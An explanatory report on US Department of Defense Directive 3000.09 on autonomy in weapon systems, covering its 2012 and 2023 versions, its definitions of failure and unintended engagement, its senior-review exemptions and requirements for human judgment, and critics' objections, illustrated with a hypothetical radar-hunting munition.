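# US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09: Autonomy in Weapon Systems and the Prevention of Unintended Engagements

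## What the directive is and what it means by an unintended engagement

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that do some or all of their own targeting. The Department issued it on 21 November 2012 and issued a revised version on 25 January 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets (use force against them) without further intervention by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapon systems, which are intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. It requires the armed services to design these weapons so that people can exercise judgment over the use of force, test them under realistic conditions, and get senior officials' approval for certain autonomous ones before formal development and again before fielding. According to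 Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the 2012 directive was the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced.

### A rule the Department sets for itself

A directive is an internal rule that binds only the Department's own components. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the instruction for writing such rules, defines policy as principles and guidelines that direct and limit the Department's own actions. (The Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War; older documents keep the old name.) A directive like 3000.09 needs the signature of the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary. To direct the public or another government agency, officials have to use the Code of Federal Regulations, the published collection of federal rules.

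The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) binds Department components including the Office of the Secretary, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defense agencies. It does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which is outside the Department, although the agency has played an active role in the use of armed drones, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) pointed out.

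The directive is also not a statute. A Deputy Secretary signed each version, and a successor can replace it without a vote in Congress. Human Rights Watch wants more durable prohibitions, so it asks for national law and an international treaty. The law of war applies to these weapons regardless of the directive. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), the directive's call for legal review restates a requirement that already covers every US weapon. Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive.

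Horowitz insists that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, though people have often mistaken it for a ban. He recalls that many Pentagon officials believed the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to think the Department was stockpiling killer robots. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Washington think tank's analysis from before the revision, agrees that there is no ban. It adds that the directive does not require a "human in the loop" either, a common phrase for a person who approves each attack.

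Horowitz is defending his own office's work, but the wording supports him, since neither version lists forbidden weapons. Both set conditions, which can rule out some designs. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 version, reads a new clause in the revision, on limits of time and area, to mean that the Department cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on when and where it attacks (Scharre 2023, in *NOTEWORTHY*). The senior officials can also reject an individual weapon without banning all weapons of its type, and the services may then not develop or field it.

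### From 2012 to 2023

Scharre was a Pentagon policy official when he led the working group behind the first version of the directive, which Ashton Carter signed as Deputy Secretary. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) says in a short purpose paragraph that it assigns responsibilities for autonomous functions in weapons and sets guidelines for reducing the failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It gives no other history or rationale.

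The Department was hearing arguments both for and against more autonomy at the time. That summer the Defense Science Board, which advises it, had urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to a note the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published the week after the directive appeared. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic had published a report two days before Carter signed the directive, but the directive had already been through a Pentagon working group, so it can hardly have been a reply to that report.

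Paul Scharre, the directive's lead drafter, told C4ISRNET for *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that the directive sets out a process for the Department to think through and review autonomous weapons. In his view, it does not settle the larger question of what the Department's policy on autonomy and human control is.

On 8 May 2017 the Department made what it called an administrative change to update organizational titles and references. The definitions and requirements stayed the same.

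Officials gave several reasons for reissuing the directive in 2023. Horowitz, then the new director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, explained in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022) that directives need to be reviewed every ten years, and this one was about to turn ten. The official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), cited advances in technology and changes in the Department's structure and in the security environment.

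Horowitz later explained the reasons for the update in more detail. Since 2012, the Department had adopted ethical principles for artificial intelligence and set up a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The war in Ukraine had shown that jamming can cut the link between a remotely piloted system and its pilot, which makes a weapon that needs no link more valuable. People had also misread the directive. On the day it was reissued, Horowitz told reporters that one aim was a common understanding inside and outside the Pentagon of what it requires, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*.

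He also called the revision "not a major policy change", and an unnamed official quoted by Garamone called it a clarification. Scharre's comparison mostly supports these descriptions. The core definition of an autonomous weapon and the central phrase about human judgment did not change, though Scharre considers several additions consequential.

### Failure and unintended engagement

Both versions of the directive have the same two aims. The first is for weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The second is to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The aims depend on each other because people decide what a weapon should attack, and minimizing failures is meant to keep the weapon to that decision.

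The second aim rests on two terms that the directive defines in its glossary. A failure is an actual or perceived "degradation or loss of intended functionality", or the inability of a system "to perform as intended or designed". The glossary follows this with a long list of possible causes:

- human error and faulty interaction between people and machines
- malfunctions, degraded communications and software coding errors
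- cyberattacks and enemy infiltration of the supply chain
- jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), decoys and other enemy actions
- unanticipated situations on the battlefield

The directive's list of causes of failure is expressly open-ended, and many of them don't involve broken equipment. For example, a failure can occur when a decoy fools a sensor that is working properly.

The 2023 directive defines an unintended engagement as an attack on people or things that US "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". The term also covers unacceptable collateral damage, meaning harm to people and things other than the target that exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire) and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 version was a little narrower because it required actual damage and referred only to what human operators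 intended. Under the 2023 text, a shot at the wrong vehicle counts even if it misses.

The directive defines failures and unintended engagements by different standards. A failure is a departure from the weapon's intended or designed behaviour. The glossary does not specify whose intention counts, so an engineer could reasonably use the design documents as the standard. An engagement is unintended if it falls outside what commanders and operators meant to attack. The two standards usually give the same result, because the designers were trying to build what the users wanted.

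Failures and unintended engagements can also occur separately. Suppose a munition circles over a set area for a set time and attacks any radar whose signal matches a library stored on board, without asking an operator. If its receiver fails and it drops into the sea, that is a failure but not an unintended engagement. If the receiver works, the munition might instead attack a friendly ship that sails into the area using a model of radar in the library because the enemy also uses it. The commander did not intend to hit that ship, so this is an unintended engagement on any reading. Whether it is also a failure is much less clear, because every part of the munition did what its designers had specified.

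The glossary defines an unintended engagement by what the force was directed against and what people had intended, and does not require that a failure caused it. The FAS note, summarizing the 2012 definitions, nevertheless described an unintended engagement as one "resulting from such a failure". The purpose paragraph can be read that way, since it mentions unintended engagements only as something that failures could lead to.

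The 2023 revision also changed what it means to minimize failures. A new sentence in the glossary defines this as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so it does not mean building a weapon that never fires. Scharre interprets this to mean that the Department does not expect zero failures, which seems to be how militaries treat every weapon. The directive does not give a number for "acceptable", but it makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

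The new sentence also explains minimizing *failure* entirely in terms of *unintended engagements*. As a side effect, a definition that had seemed to be about the machine again depends on what commanders and operators wanted.

### Hardware faults, software faults and specification errors

The friendly ship illustrates a kind of error that the glossary does not name. A lawn sprinkler on a timer helps explain it. If the valve sticks open and the sprinkler floods the garden, that is a hardware fault, because a component has broken. If the specification calls for watering at six in the morning but a slip in the code makes the sprinkler run at six in the evening, that is a software fault, because the code departs from its specification.

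Finally, suppose the valve and the code are both fine, but the sprinkler comes on at six in the morning, as specified, during a rainstorm. The owner didn't want this, but nobody wrote in an exception for rain. This is a specification error, a mistake in the instructions or criteria themselves, so that a system working exactly as designed does what its users did not want.

In the radar-hunting munition, a cracked antenna would be a hardware fault, and a matching routine that looked up the wrong library entry would be a software fault. The attack on the friendly ship comes from a specification error. The rule was to attack any matching radar, and whoever wrote it did not allow for a friendly ship with the same equipment. Comparing the munition with its specification would not reveal the problem, because the munition meets the specification.

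The glossary can support reading the directive as covering errors of this sort or as covering only faults in hardware and software. In favor of the narrower reading, it lists malfunctions and software coding errors as causes of failure, but not wrong instructions. A strict reader could also argue that a weapon that performed as designed has not failed, so the guidelines on failure do not apply to it.

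However, the directive's list of causes of failure is open-ended, and it already includes human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, either of which might describe the case of the friendly ship. Whether the weapon failed also depends on how the "or" in "as intended or designed" is read. A weapon that follows its design but defeats its users' intention has failed if departing from either standard is enough, but not if it has to depart from both.

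I don't expect the definitions alone to settle this, and some imprecision in them is understandable. It matters more whether the directive requires anyone designing, testing or approving a weapon to ask both whether its rules for choosing targets are right and whether the weapon follows them. The wording may change, since in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days.

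## Deciding which weapons are covered and which need senior approval

The radar-hunting munition that attacked a friendly ship would have needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Many guided missiles need neither approval, although their designers can also write bad targeting rules. This is because the Department classifies the weapons differently, and a weapon's classification largely determines who examines its targeting rules.

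The 2023 version of the directive includes a flow chart for deciding which weapons need senior review. The chart has four questions about an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon proposed for formal development or fielding. If the answer to any of them is "yes", the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process without senior review. Otherwise, it goes to the senior officials. The chart doesn't test whether the directive covers the weapon, so a developer has to settle that first.

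### What the directive leaves out

The directive applies to weapons that use lethal or non-lethal force, and it expressly includes guided munitions capable of selecting targets automatically. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without people on board
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
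- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Most of these exclusions follow from the directive's subject, which is autonomy in weapon systems. An unguided shell can't select a target after it is fired, and a soldier steering a wire-guided missile chooses its target throughout the flight. An unarmed surveillance drone can't attack anything, but the directive covers it once someone arms it.

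It is harder to explain why the directive excludes mines and cyberspace capabilities, because some of them could arguably meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. A sea mine that explodes when it senses a large ship, for example, needs no operator at the moment of attack. The directive gives no reason for leaving mines out. On cyber, Horowitz told DefenseScoop that other policies already govern those systems and that the Department did not think it necessary to add a cyber requirement "at this time" (*Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*).

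The 2023 text added an exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems, which matters most for software that recommends targets. Suppose a program sifts satellite images and lists buildings that look like missile depots. An officer picks one, and an aircraft bombs it. The program applied no force and the officer selected the target, so the Department can treat the program as an intelligence tool and classify only the aircraft and its bomb. The directive doesn't fully settle this by itself, because its glossary leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the Department's dictionary of military terms.

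If the same program ran on board an armed drone, the directive would cover it as part of the weapon. The glossary lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. The drone would still not need senior review if its software only cued potential targets.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande object to this boundary in CSIS's 2026 analysis *Defining Autonomy*. They argue that people still read the definition with a drone or a munition in mind, while the decision to strike is moving into software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets to many drones at once. They want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, including software that only commands other weapons.

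Much of this may already follow from the present wording. Bondar and Mande themselves call the definition functional rather than physical. If software picked targets and ordered launchers to fire without anyone approving the choice, it would be hard not to call it part of a weapon system. Software that only recommends targets is different, because a person still selects them.

The Pentagon relies on this difference. An official told Bloomberg that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's June 2026 report *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the same report, the Pentagon approved a revision of US targeting doctrine in April that envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A tool that moved from recommending actions to initiating them would need to be classified again. Officials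 could easily miss this change, since it might be a software update to something nobody had counted as a weapon.

### Autonomous or semi-autonomous

The flow chart begins with two exemptions from senior review. A weapon needs no new review if an earlier senior approval covers it and it doesn't differ substantially from what the officials approved. A weapon also needs no senior review if its developer intends it only for semi-autonomous use.

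An autonomous weapon can select its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The category depends on who selects the target and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. Gregory Allen's analysis for CSIS gives the example of a Pentagon official who wanted to use AI to optimize the flight of hypersonic missiles. This would not change the missiles' category, because the AI would not be selecting targets.

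A semi-autonomous weapon may, by itself, find, track and identify potential targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time its shots and steer itself through the last stretch of flight. The operator must still decide which targets to attack.

An operator may select a group of targets as well as a single target, but the 2012 text did not define a group. A developer could have argued that "enemy tanks of this model" was a specific target group, and that the operator selected it by loading a description of the model into the weapon. Almost any autonomous weapon would then count as semi-autonomous, because somebody always specifies what kind of thing it should attack.

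The 2023 text rules this out. "A particular flight of enemy aircraft" is a specific target group, as is a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, but a type of target, such as a model of aircraft, is not. The operator therefore has to select the particular aircraft. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the revision because it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is.

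The 2023 revision also changed the definition of target selection, from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, as the 2012 version had it, to the "identification" of a target for engagement. Because a semi-autonomous weapon may identify *potential* targets, the difference between what the weapon may do and what the operator must do now depends in large part on the word "potential".

The directive can class a homing missile as semi-autonomous even if it locks on after launch. Such a missile flies toward where its target should be, switches on its seeker (the sensor in its nose) and homes in on what the seeker detects, without an operator having to confirm it. The missile counts as semi-autonomous provided that the people firing it use tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

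Suppose a crew has tracked an enemy frigate in open water and sets a missile's seeker to switch on where the frigate should be in four minutes. If no other ship is in view, the missile homes in on the frigate the crew chose. If the crew fired the same missile into a crowded strait on a guess, it might home in on a ship that nobody had selected. The classification therefore depends on what the crew did before firing. The crew doesn't have to guarantee that the missile homes in on the chosen ship, only to make that as likely as their procedures can.

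### The four exemptions

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of weapons from senior review. One is semi-autonomous weapons, and the other three are autonomous weapons that the Department of Defense considers acceptable without that review. The 2012 text had three exemptions, and the 2023 revision changed most of their terms.

| Exempt group | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt. On an unmanned platform, the design had to prevent attacks on targets no operator had selected if communications failed | Exempt if the weapon has no mode intended to be autonomous. No separate rule on lost communications |
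| Supervised autonomous weapons defending people | Local defense of manned installations and platforms against urgent or massed attacks; may not select humans as targets | Same purpose, against "materiel targets" only; now includes networked defense |
| Supervised autonomous weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt against materiel targets, when the vehicles or vessels are on operational deployment |
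| Autonomous weapons using non-lethal, non-kinetic force | Exempt against materiel targets | Exempt against materiel targets |

An exempt weapon still has to meet the directive's requirements for design and testing, and it still goes through the Department's ordinary approvals.

Many weapons have several modes. Scharre gives the examples of Aegis, the combat system on US Navy ships, and Patriot, the Army's air and missile defense system. Under the clause about modes, a weapon with even one mode that its developer intends to be autonomous can't use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, though it may still qualify for another exemption.

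The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not start selecting targets by themselves if they lost the link to their operator. The 2023 text has no such requirement. The omission may matter less than it seems, because a drone whose designers intend it to carry on alone when its link is jammed has an autonomous mode, and so loses the exemption from senior approval. But the old rule required designers to prevent the behavior, whereas the 2023 exemption depends only on what they intended.

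The 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive set roughly the same limit on targeting people, in different words. The 2012 text allowed supervised defensive weapons to select targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 text replaces that phrase with "materiel", the military's term for equipment, and Scharre finds no change of substance. People can still be harmed under either wording, because an aircraft is materiel and may have a pilot in it. Neither version forbids autonomous weapons that target people, but a developer who wanted one would have to take it through senior review.

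The 2012 text required a supervised weapon to be at the installation or on board the platform it defended, so people nearby could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text expands this to include networked defense, in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the site it defends. An operator must still be able to stop the weapon, but may now need a communications link to do so.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles loosens the approval rules further. Scharre points out that the Department can now put a supervised system like Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without the special approval that the 2012 text would have required. When a supervised weapon defends people, it must be for "local defense" against attacks that are time-critical (too fast for a slower response) or that come in numbers meant to overwhelm the defenders. Scharre noticed that the new exemption has no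 such limit. As worded, the directive gives a supervised weapon more latitude when it protects an uncrewed boat than when it protects a crewed destroyer, which could be a drafting oversight. The word "defending" still excludes weapons that search for targets.

The remaining exemption covers weapons used against equipment without killing anyone or physically striking anything. The 2012 text gave some forms of electronic attack as an example, and automatically jamming an enemy radio would probably qualify.

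### Four weapons, classified

A ship's close-in defense gun is the easiest case. It uses radar to track incoming missiles and, in automatic mode, fires without waiting for an operator, so it is autonomous, whatever its age. If the crew can stop it in time, it is also operator-supervised. It then needs no senior review under either version of the directive, because it defends a crewed ship against time-critical attacks and its targets, missiles, are materiel. The 2012 version would have required review for the same gun on an uncrewed ship, but the 2023 version would not. If the Navy wanted the gun to fire automatically at swimmers, the gun would lose its exemption because swimmers are not materiel.

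A Patriot battery in automatic mode selects and engages incoming missiles or aircraft while its operators watch and can intervene. When it defends an air base, it fits the exemption for static defense of installations with personnel. A battery protecting a column of moving vehicles would not have qualified under the 2012 text, which allowed only onboard defense of manned platforms, but it could now count as networked defense. It is less clear whether the exemption covers defending a city, since the glossary doesn't define "installation".

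Patriot was also in service long before the directive. The chart begins with a proposal to develop or field a weapon, so Patriot would normally be considered for review only if someone modified it. The exemption does not mean that the weapon has been found safe, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

A homing missile that locks on after launch is semi-autonomous if its crew has selected a target and uses procedures that keep other objects out of the seeker's view. It then needs no senior review, even if it is lethal and purely offensive. If its designers added a mode that searched a wide area for any ship of a given class, the whole weapon would need review, including the previously exempt mode.

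The result is different for the **example weapon**, the hypothetical munition that seeks out radars. Its operators set the patrol area, the time limit and the library of radar signals before launch. After that, nobody can call it off, and if it detects no match before the time runs out, it ditches.

Allen describes a real weapon that works in much the same way, the Israeli Harpy drone. It can circle for up to nine hours and attack radars whose emissions match a stored library. The drone is decades old and doesn't need machine learning to do this. Its manufacturer openly calls it autonomous.

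None of the exclusions applies to the example weapon, because it is armed, guides itself and isn't a mine. The weapon is autonomous because its operators have chosen only models of radar, which are types of target, and have not selected a specific target group. The patrol area limits where the munition may attack, but it doesn't change this classification, because the operators still don't know which radars, if any, are inside the area.

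The defensive exemptions don't apply either, because no operator supervises the weapon and it searches for targets instead of protecting anything. The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force doesn't apply because the weapon destroys what it hits. Unless an earlier approval covers it, the weapon needs senior review before formal development and again before fielding.

Using the munition slightly differently could change the answer. If scouts had located one particular radar, and the operators shrank the patrol area until only that radar was likely to be inside, the munition would resemble the missile fired at the frigate, and its developer could argue that it was semi-autonomous. But to claim the exemption, the developer would have to intend the weapon to be used only in that way.

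### The dispute over the definitions

Critics have called the definitions too vague and too easy to misread. Noah Tan argued that they are too vague in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security in July 2026, after the White House had ordered an update of the directive and a yearly review of it. He wants the definitions clarified rather than replaced.

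Tan's best example concerns the specific target group. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan asks whether the swarm may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander selected a particular formation, but the drones would have to determine which tanks had been in it.

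The 2023 text partly answers this by requiring a weapon to end an engagement or get more input from an operator if it can't complete the engagement within limits consistent with its commander's and operators' intentions. A cautious designer would therefore have the swarm stop or ask an operator. The comparison with homing missiles supports the same conclusion, because once the tanks have mixed with others, no procedure can keep the wrong ones out of view. But Tan is right that the definition doesn't specify how long a group remains a group after it breaks up. The Department could add his case as a worked example with very little effort.

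He also doubts that the categories will suit AI systems that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders, or networks in which no single weapon selects the target. This is close to Bondar and Mande's complaint, and the same reply partly answers it. The test depends on whether an operator selects the target, a question that applies to networks as well as missiles. It may be much harder to answer for a network, where several programs might each contribute part of the choice.

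Allen had already raised the complaint about misreading before the revision, quoting a colonel who worked on requirements for drone defense and believed that policy required a person to authorize each engagement. In fact, the 2012 text could exempt autonomy for shooting down drones even from senior review. Allen also quoted a four-star general who thought that policy required a human in any decision to use lethal force against a person. Allen recommended better guidance, including a published diagram showing which weapons need review.

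The Department did much of what he asked. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, argued that the new definitions, the flow chart and a working group to advise the services would help demystify the process. Kahn was writing within two months of the revision, too early to know whether they had.

Some confusion about the policy remains. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still had to correct news reports that US policy prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. Tan considers it a natural reading of the directive that the US military currently authorizes no offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The text contains no such statement and only requires senior review for them.

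A more serious objection is that the rules depend partly on intent. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do but a semi-autonomous weapon by what somebody intends it to do, so one weapon can meet both definitions. The exemptions also apply to weapons "intended to be used" in certain ways. A developer could therefore build a drone capable of attacking on its own, state that an operator will always approve its targets, and avoid senior review.

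The word "intended" in the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons is easy to overlook. The Congressional Research Service describes these weapons as ones that "only engage" what an operator has selected, and Just Security describes them as ones that "can" only do so. Either description would set a stricter test than the directive does.

Tan observes that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". He says the Altius drone, made by the defense company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on each target.

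Part of the answer is that the directive can hardly avoid considering intention. A test based only on capability would also cover homing missiles, which can physically hit the wrong ship and whose crews follow procedures to prevent that. The Department would then have to submit many familiar missiles to three busy senior officials for approval.

The 2023 text also has several checks against stating a weapon's purpose in a way that conveniently exempts it from review. Acquisition rules must require someone to document the claim that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box to check, and notes that before 2023 the acquisition process never required anyone to ask whether a weapon was exempt. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. If a service later adds an autonomous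 mode to an exempt weapon, the modification needs senior review unless another exemption covers it.

These checks are better at catching a later change of purpose than a doubtful original one. The directive does not require anyone outside the program to confirm the original classification, and the working group advises on it only when a service or agency asks. If the developer of the example weapon added a prompt requiring an operator to approve each radar before the munition dives, the weapon could be semi-autonomous. But if crews can switch off the prompt in software, the classification depends on whether the developer intended them to do so, and the developer records that intention.

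## Designing a weapon for appropriate levels of human judgment

Adding an approval prompt might change how the Department classifies the radar-hunting munition but wouldn't settle whether the munition is well designed. The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review, to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "judgment". US officials explained both words in papers for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, held under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

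### Judgment before launch

The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every situation. The right level can vary between weapons, between kinds of warfare, and even between functions of the same weapon. The paper adds that less human involvement is sometimes better, as with the Phalanx close-in gun, Aegis and Patriot, which can hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

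The same paper distinguishes judgment from control. An operator could control every part of a weapon but exercise almost no judgment, if he only presses a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike. Automation can also help people carry out their intentions by taking control away from them. For example, the US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft when it is about to fly into the ground, as the pilot would want, and hands it back once the danger has passed.

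On this view, people can exercise judgment before launch by deciding when, where and against what a weapon may use force. Nobody has to approve each attack, so CSIS could say that the directive requires no "human in the loop". The 2023 text makes this clearer. It requires senior officials to verify, before formal development, that the design allows for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". The 2012 text had no such phrase. Scharre explains the addition by noting that how people use a weapon affects its safety and even its lawfulness.

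The US position covers weapons that find their own targets. The 2018 paper mentions the HARM anti-radar missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which sense categories of targets and guide themselves to them. US officials deny that this delegates a decision to a machine, because the weapon is carrying out the intentions of the force that fired it. But under the directive, selecting targets is what makes a weapon autonomous. The two positions are consistent only if deciding to use force is separate from selecting the target. The commander can then decide that certain models of radar in a certain area may be attacked, and leave the munition to determine which radar it hits.

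### What designers and trainers have to provide

To apply the general rule, the directive first requires a weapon to stay within limits on time and area, and to stop or get an operator's input if it can't. The 2012 version limited only time. Neither version sets a maximum number of hours or square miles, so the right limits depend on the mission.

The 2018 US paper gives a good reason to limit how long a weapon can operate. An attack on a target that a commander authorized can still be unintended if the facts change before the weapon strikes, for example because of a ceasefire. An operator can recall the weapon only if it has a working link. Otherwise it continues until its time limit expires, so the commander has to choose a period over which the order is likely to remain right.

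The duty to stop or ask works only for conditions the weapon can detect. A munition can compare its position with a boundary and its clock with a deadline. If jamming leaves it without a reliable position, a careful designer would make it stop, because it can no longer determine whether it is inside its area. But it can't detect that an attack would go against its commander's wishes unless somebody has turned those wishes into something it can measure.

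The controls and displays must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly showing which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. They must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The 2012 text used "traceable" instead of "transparent". The directive doesn't explain either word, but "traceable" suggests that someone can reconstruct what happened, while "transparent" suggests that an operator can understand it at the time.

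The 2023 text also requires that the relevant personnel be able to understand, audit and explain a weapon's technologies and data sources. Scharre connects this new rule with deep learning, the training of large neural networks, whose outputs are often hard to explain. The rule is also useful for simpler weapons. The radar-hunting munition's most important data source is its library, and people need to be able to check where the entries came from.

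Finally, the services must certify that operators have enough training to exercise appropriate judgment and use the weapon carefully and lawfully. They must also periodically review their training, doctrine and tactics so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do under realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes.

The directive requires certification of training only for operators. That makes sense when an operator approves each target, but less sense when a commander makes the most important decisions before an operator touches the weapon. The commander must still receive suitable training, but the directive doesn't require anybody to certify it.

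### Who decides what about the example weapon

The directive doesn't assign the decisions about a munition to particular people. For the example weapon, a service might reasonably divide them like this:

| Who | When | What they decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | During development | How closely a signal must match the library, and whether a match is enough to attack | How radar signals vary in practice, and how an enemy might imitate them |
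| Intelligence staff | Before the mission | Which models of radar go into the library | Who uses each model, including friendly forces and civilians |
| Commander | During planning | Whether to use the munition, where, and for how long | What else will be in the area, and how often the munition makes mistakes |
| Operators | Just before launch | Whether the settings match the order, and whether to launch | The settings now loaded, the munition's condition, and any recent change in the situation |
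| Nobody | After launch | Nothing | Nothing |

US officials have accepted that weapons may be used in roughly this way. The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), another paper for the Geneva talks, proposed that the law of war permits weapons to select and engage targets that the operator did not specifically intend to strike at the moment of activation. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. To estimate that harm, a commander should consider:

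- whether civilians or civilian objects will be in the area while the weapon is operating
- how well the weapon selects and engages military targets
- what risk civilians face when it hits those targets
- how many military targets it is likely to find there
- how well any precautions will work

The precautions might include warning ships and aircraft, monitoring the weapon, or building it to destroy or deactivate itself. Monitoring the example weapon after launch isn't useful because nobody can call it off. It does ditch when its time runs out, which is a form of self-deactivation.

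The commander's information about the area can be wrong even when the munition works properly. Suppose the plan allows the munition to operate over a stretch of sea for two hours, and the display correctly shows the area, the timer and the version of the library. The commander knows that a friendly ship may pass through but doesn't know that its radar matches an entry in the library. The intelligence staff know about the match but not the ship's route. Both have exercised judgment, but the munition may still attack the friendly ship.

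A better interface could list the friendly and civilian users of every radar in the library and compare them with known ship movements. The requirement for a readily understandable display doesn't clearly cover this, because a display can be easy to understand and still omit a fact that would have changed the commander's mind.

The directive also requires clear procedures to deactivate functions, but it doesn't specify that deactivation must remain possible after launch. For the example weapon, procedures for switching the munition off on the launcher might therefore be enough. They might not be enough if the munition used AI to recognize signals, because the directive applies the Department's ethical principles to AI capabilities, and one of those principles calls for the ability "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

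A munition that ditches when a timer runs out could arguably meet this principle, but the timer runs regardless of how the munition behaves. The directive never defines AI, so two munitions that behave identically might face different requirements because their software was written differently.

### The two deletions

The 2012 text usually referred to a "human operator", and the 2023 text refers to an "operator". The Department of Defense defined an operator in the 2023 glossary as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so the change does not let one program supervise another. Human Rights Watch noted this definition when it reported the change.

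Like the old phrase, the new definition doesn't specify how closely a person must be involved. Someone watching a hundred drones is as much an operator as someone steering one.

The other, more substantive deletion is the Department of Defense's 2012 rule on lost communications, which directly governed the design of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Under the 2023 revision, how the directive treats such a weapon in this situation depends instead on how the weapon is classified.

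Other parts of the 2023 text still constrain what happens when a link fails. The directive lists degraded communications and jamming as causes of failure, so designers have to keep their consequences to acceptable levels. If a drone needs more operator input to stay within its commander's intentions but has lost its link, it must end the engagement. A drone designed with an autonomous mode may not need further input if it is still within its limits.

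The constraint is tighter for an operator-supervised weapon, which is defined as one designed to let operators intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". Degraded communications can cause such a failure, so a remote weapon that kept firing after it lost its link would probably not meet the definition. It would be safer to design it to stop. The Department could have stated this in a sentence, but readers have to infer it from two glossary entries.

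### Judgment or "meaningful human control"

Human Rights Watch considers this standard inadequate. It objects that the directive does not make clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who determines it. It prefers "meaningful human control", the more common term in international discussions. In its view, control includes both judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. It wants countries to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. It wants rules to ensure that people keep meaningful control of all other autonomous weapons.

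The organization was also troubled that the 2023 revision removed several references to "control" from the 2012 text, including a warning about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An unnamed Pentagon official said at a briefing for advocacy groups that the Department made this change for technical accuracy and because people kept asking how control differed from judgment.

The 2023 text still covers hackers, but it refers instead to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The word "control" also remains in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which requires that "operator control is retained" over the decision to select targets.

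US officials have given several reasons for resisting a general standard of control. In the 2018 paper they argued that:

- methods of control differ so much between weapons that lessons from one may not apply to another
- the law of war aims to protect civilians and has never treated control as an end in itself
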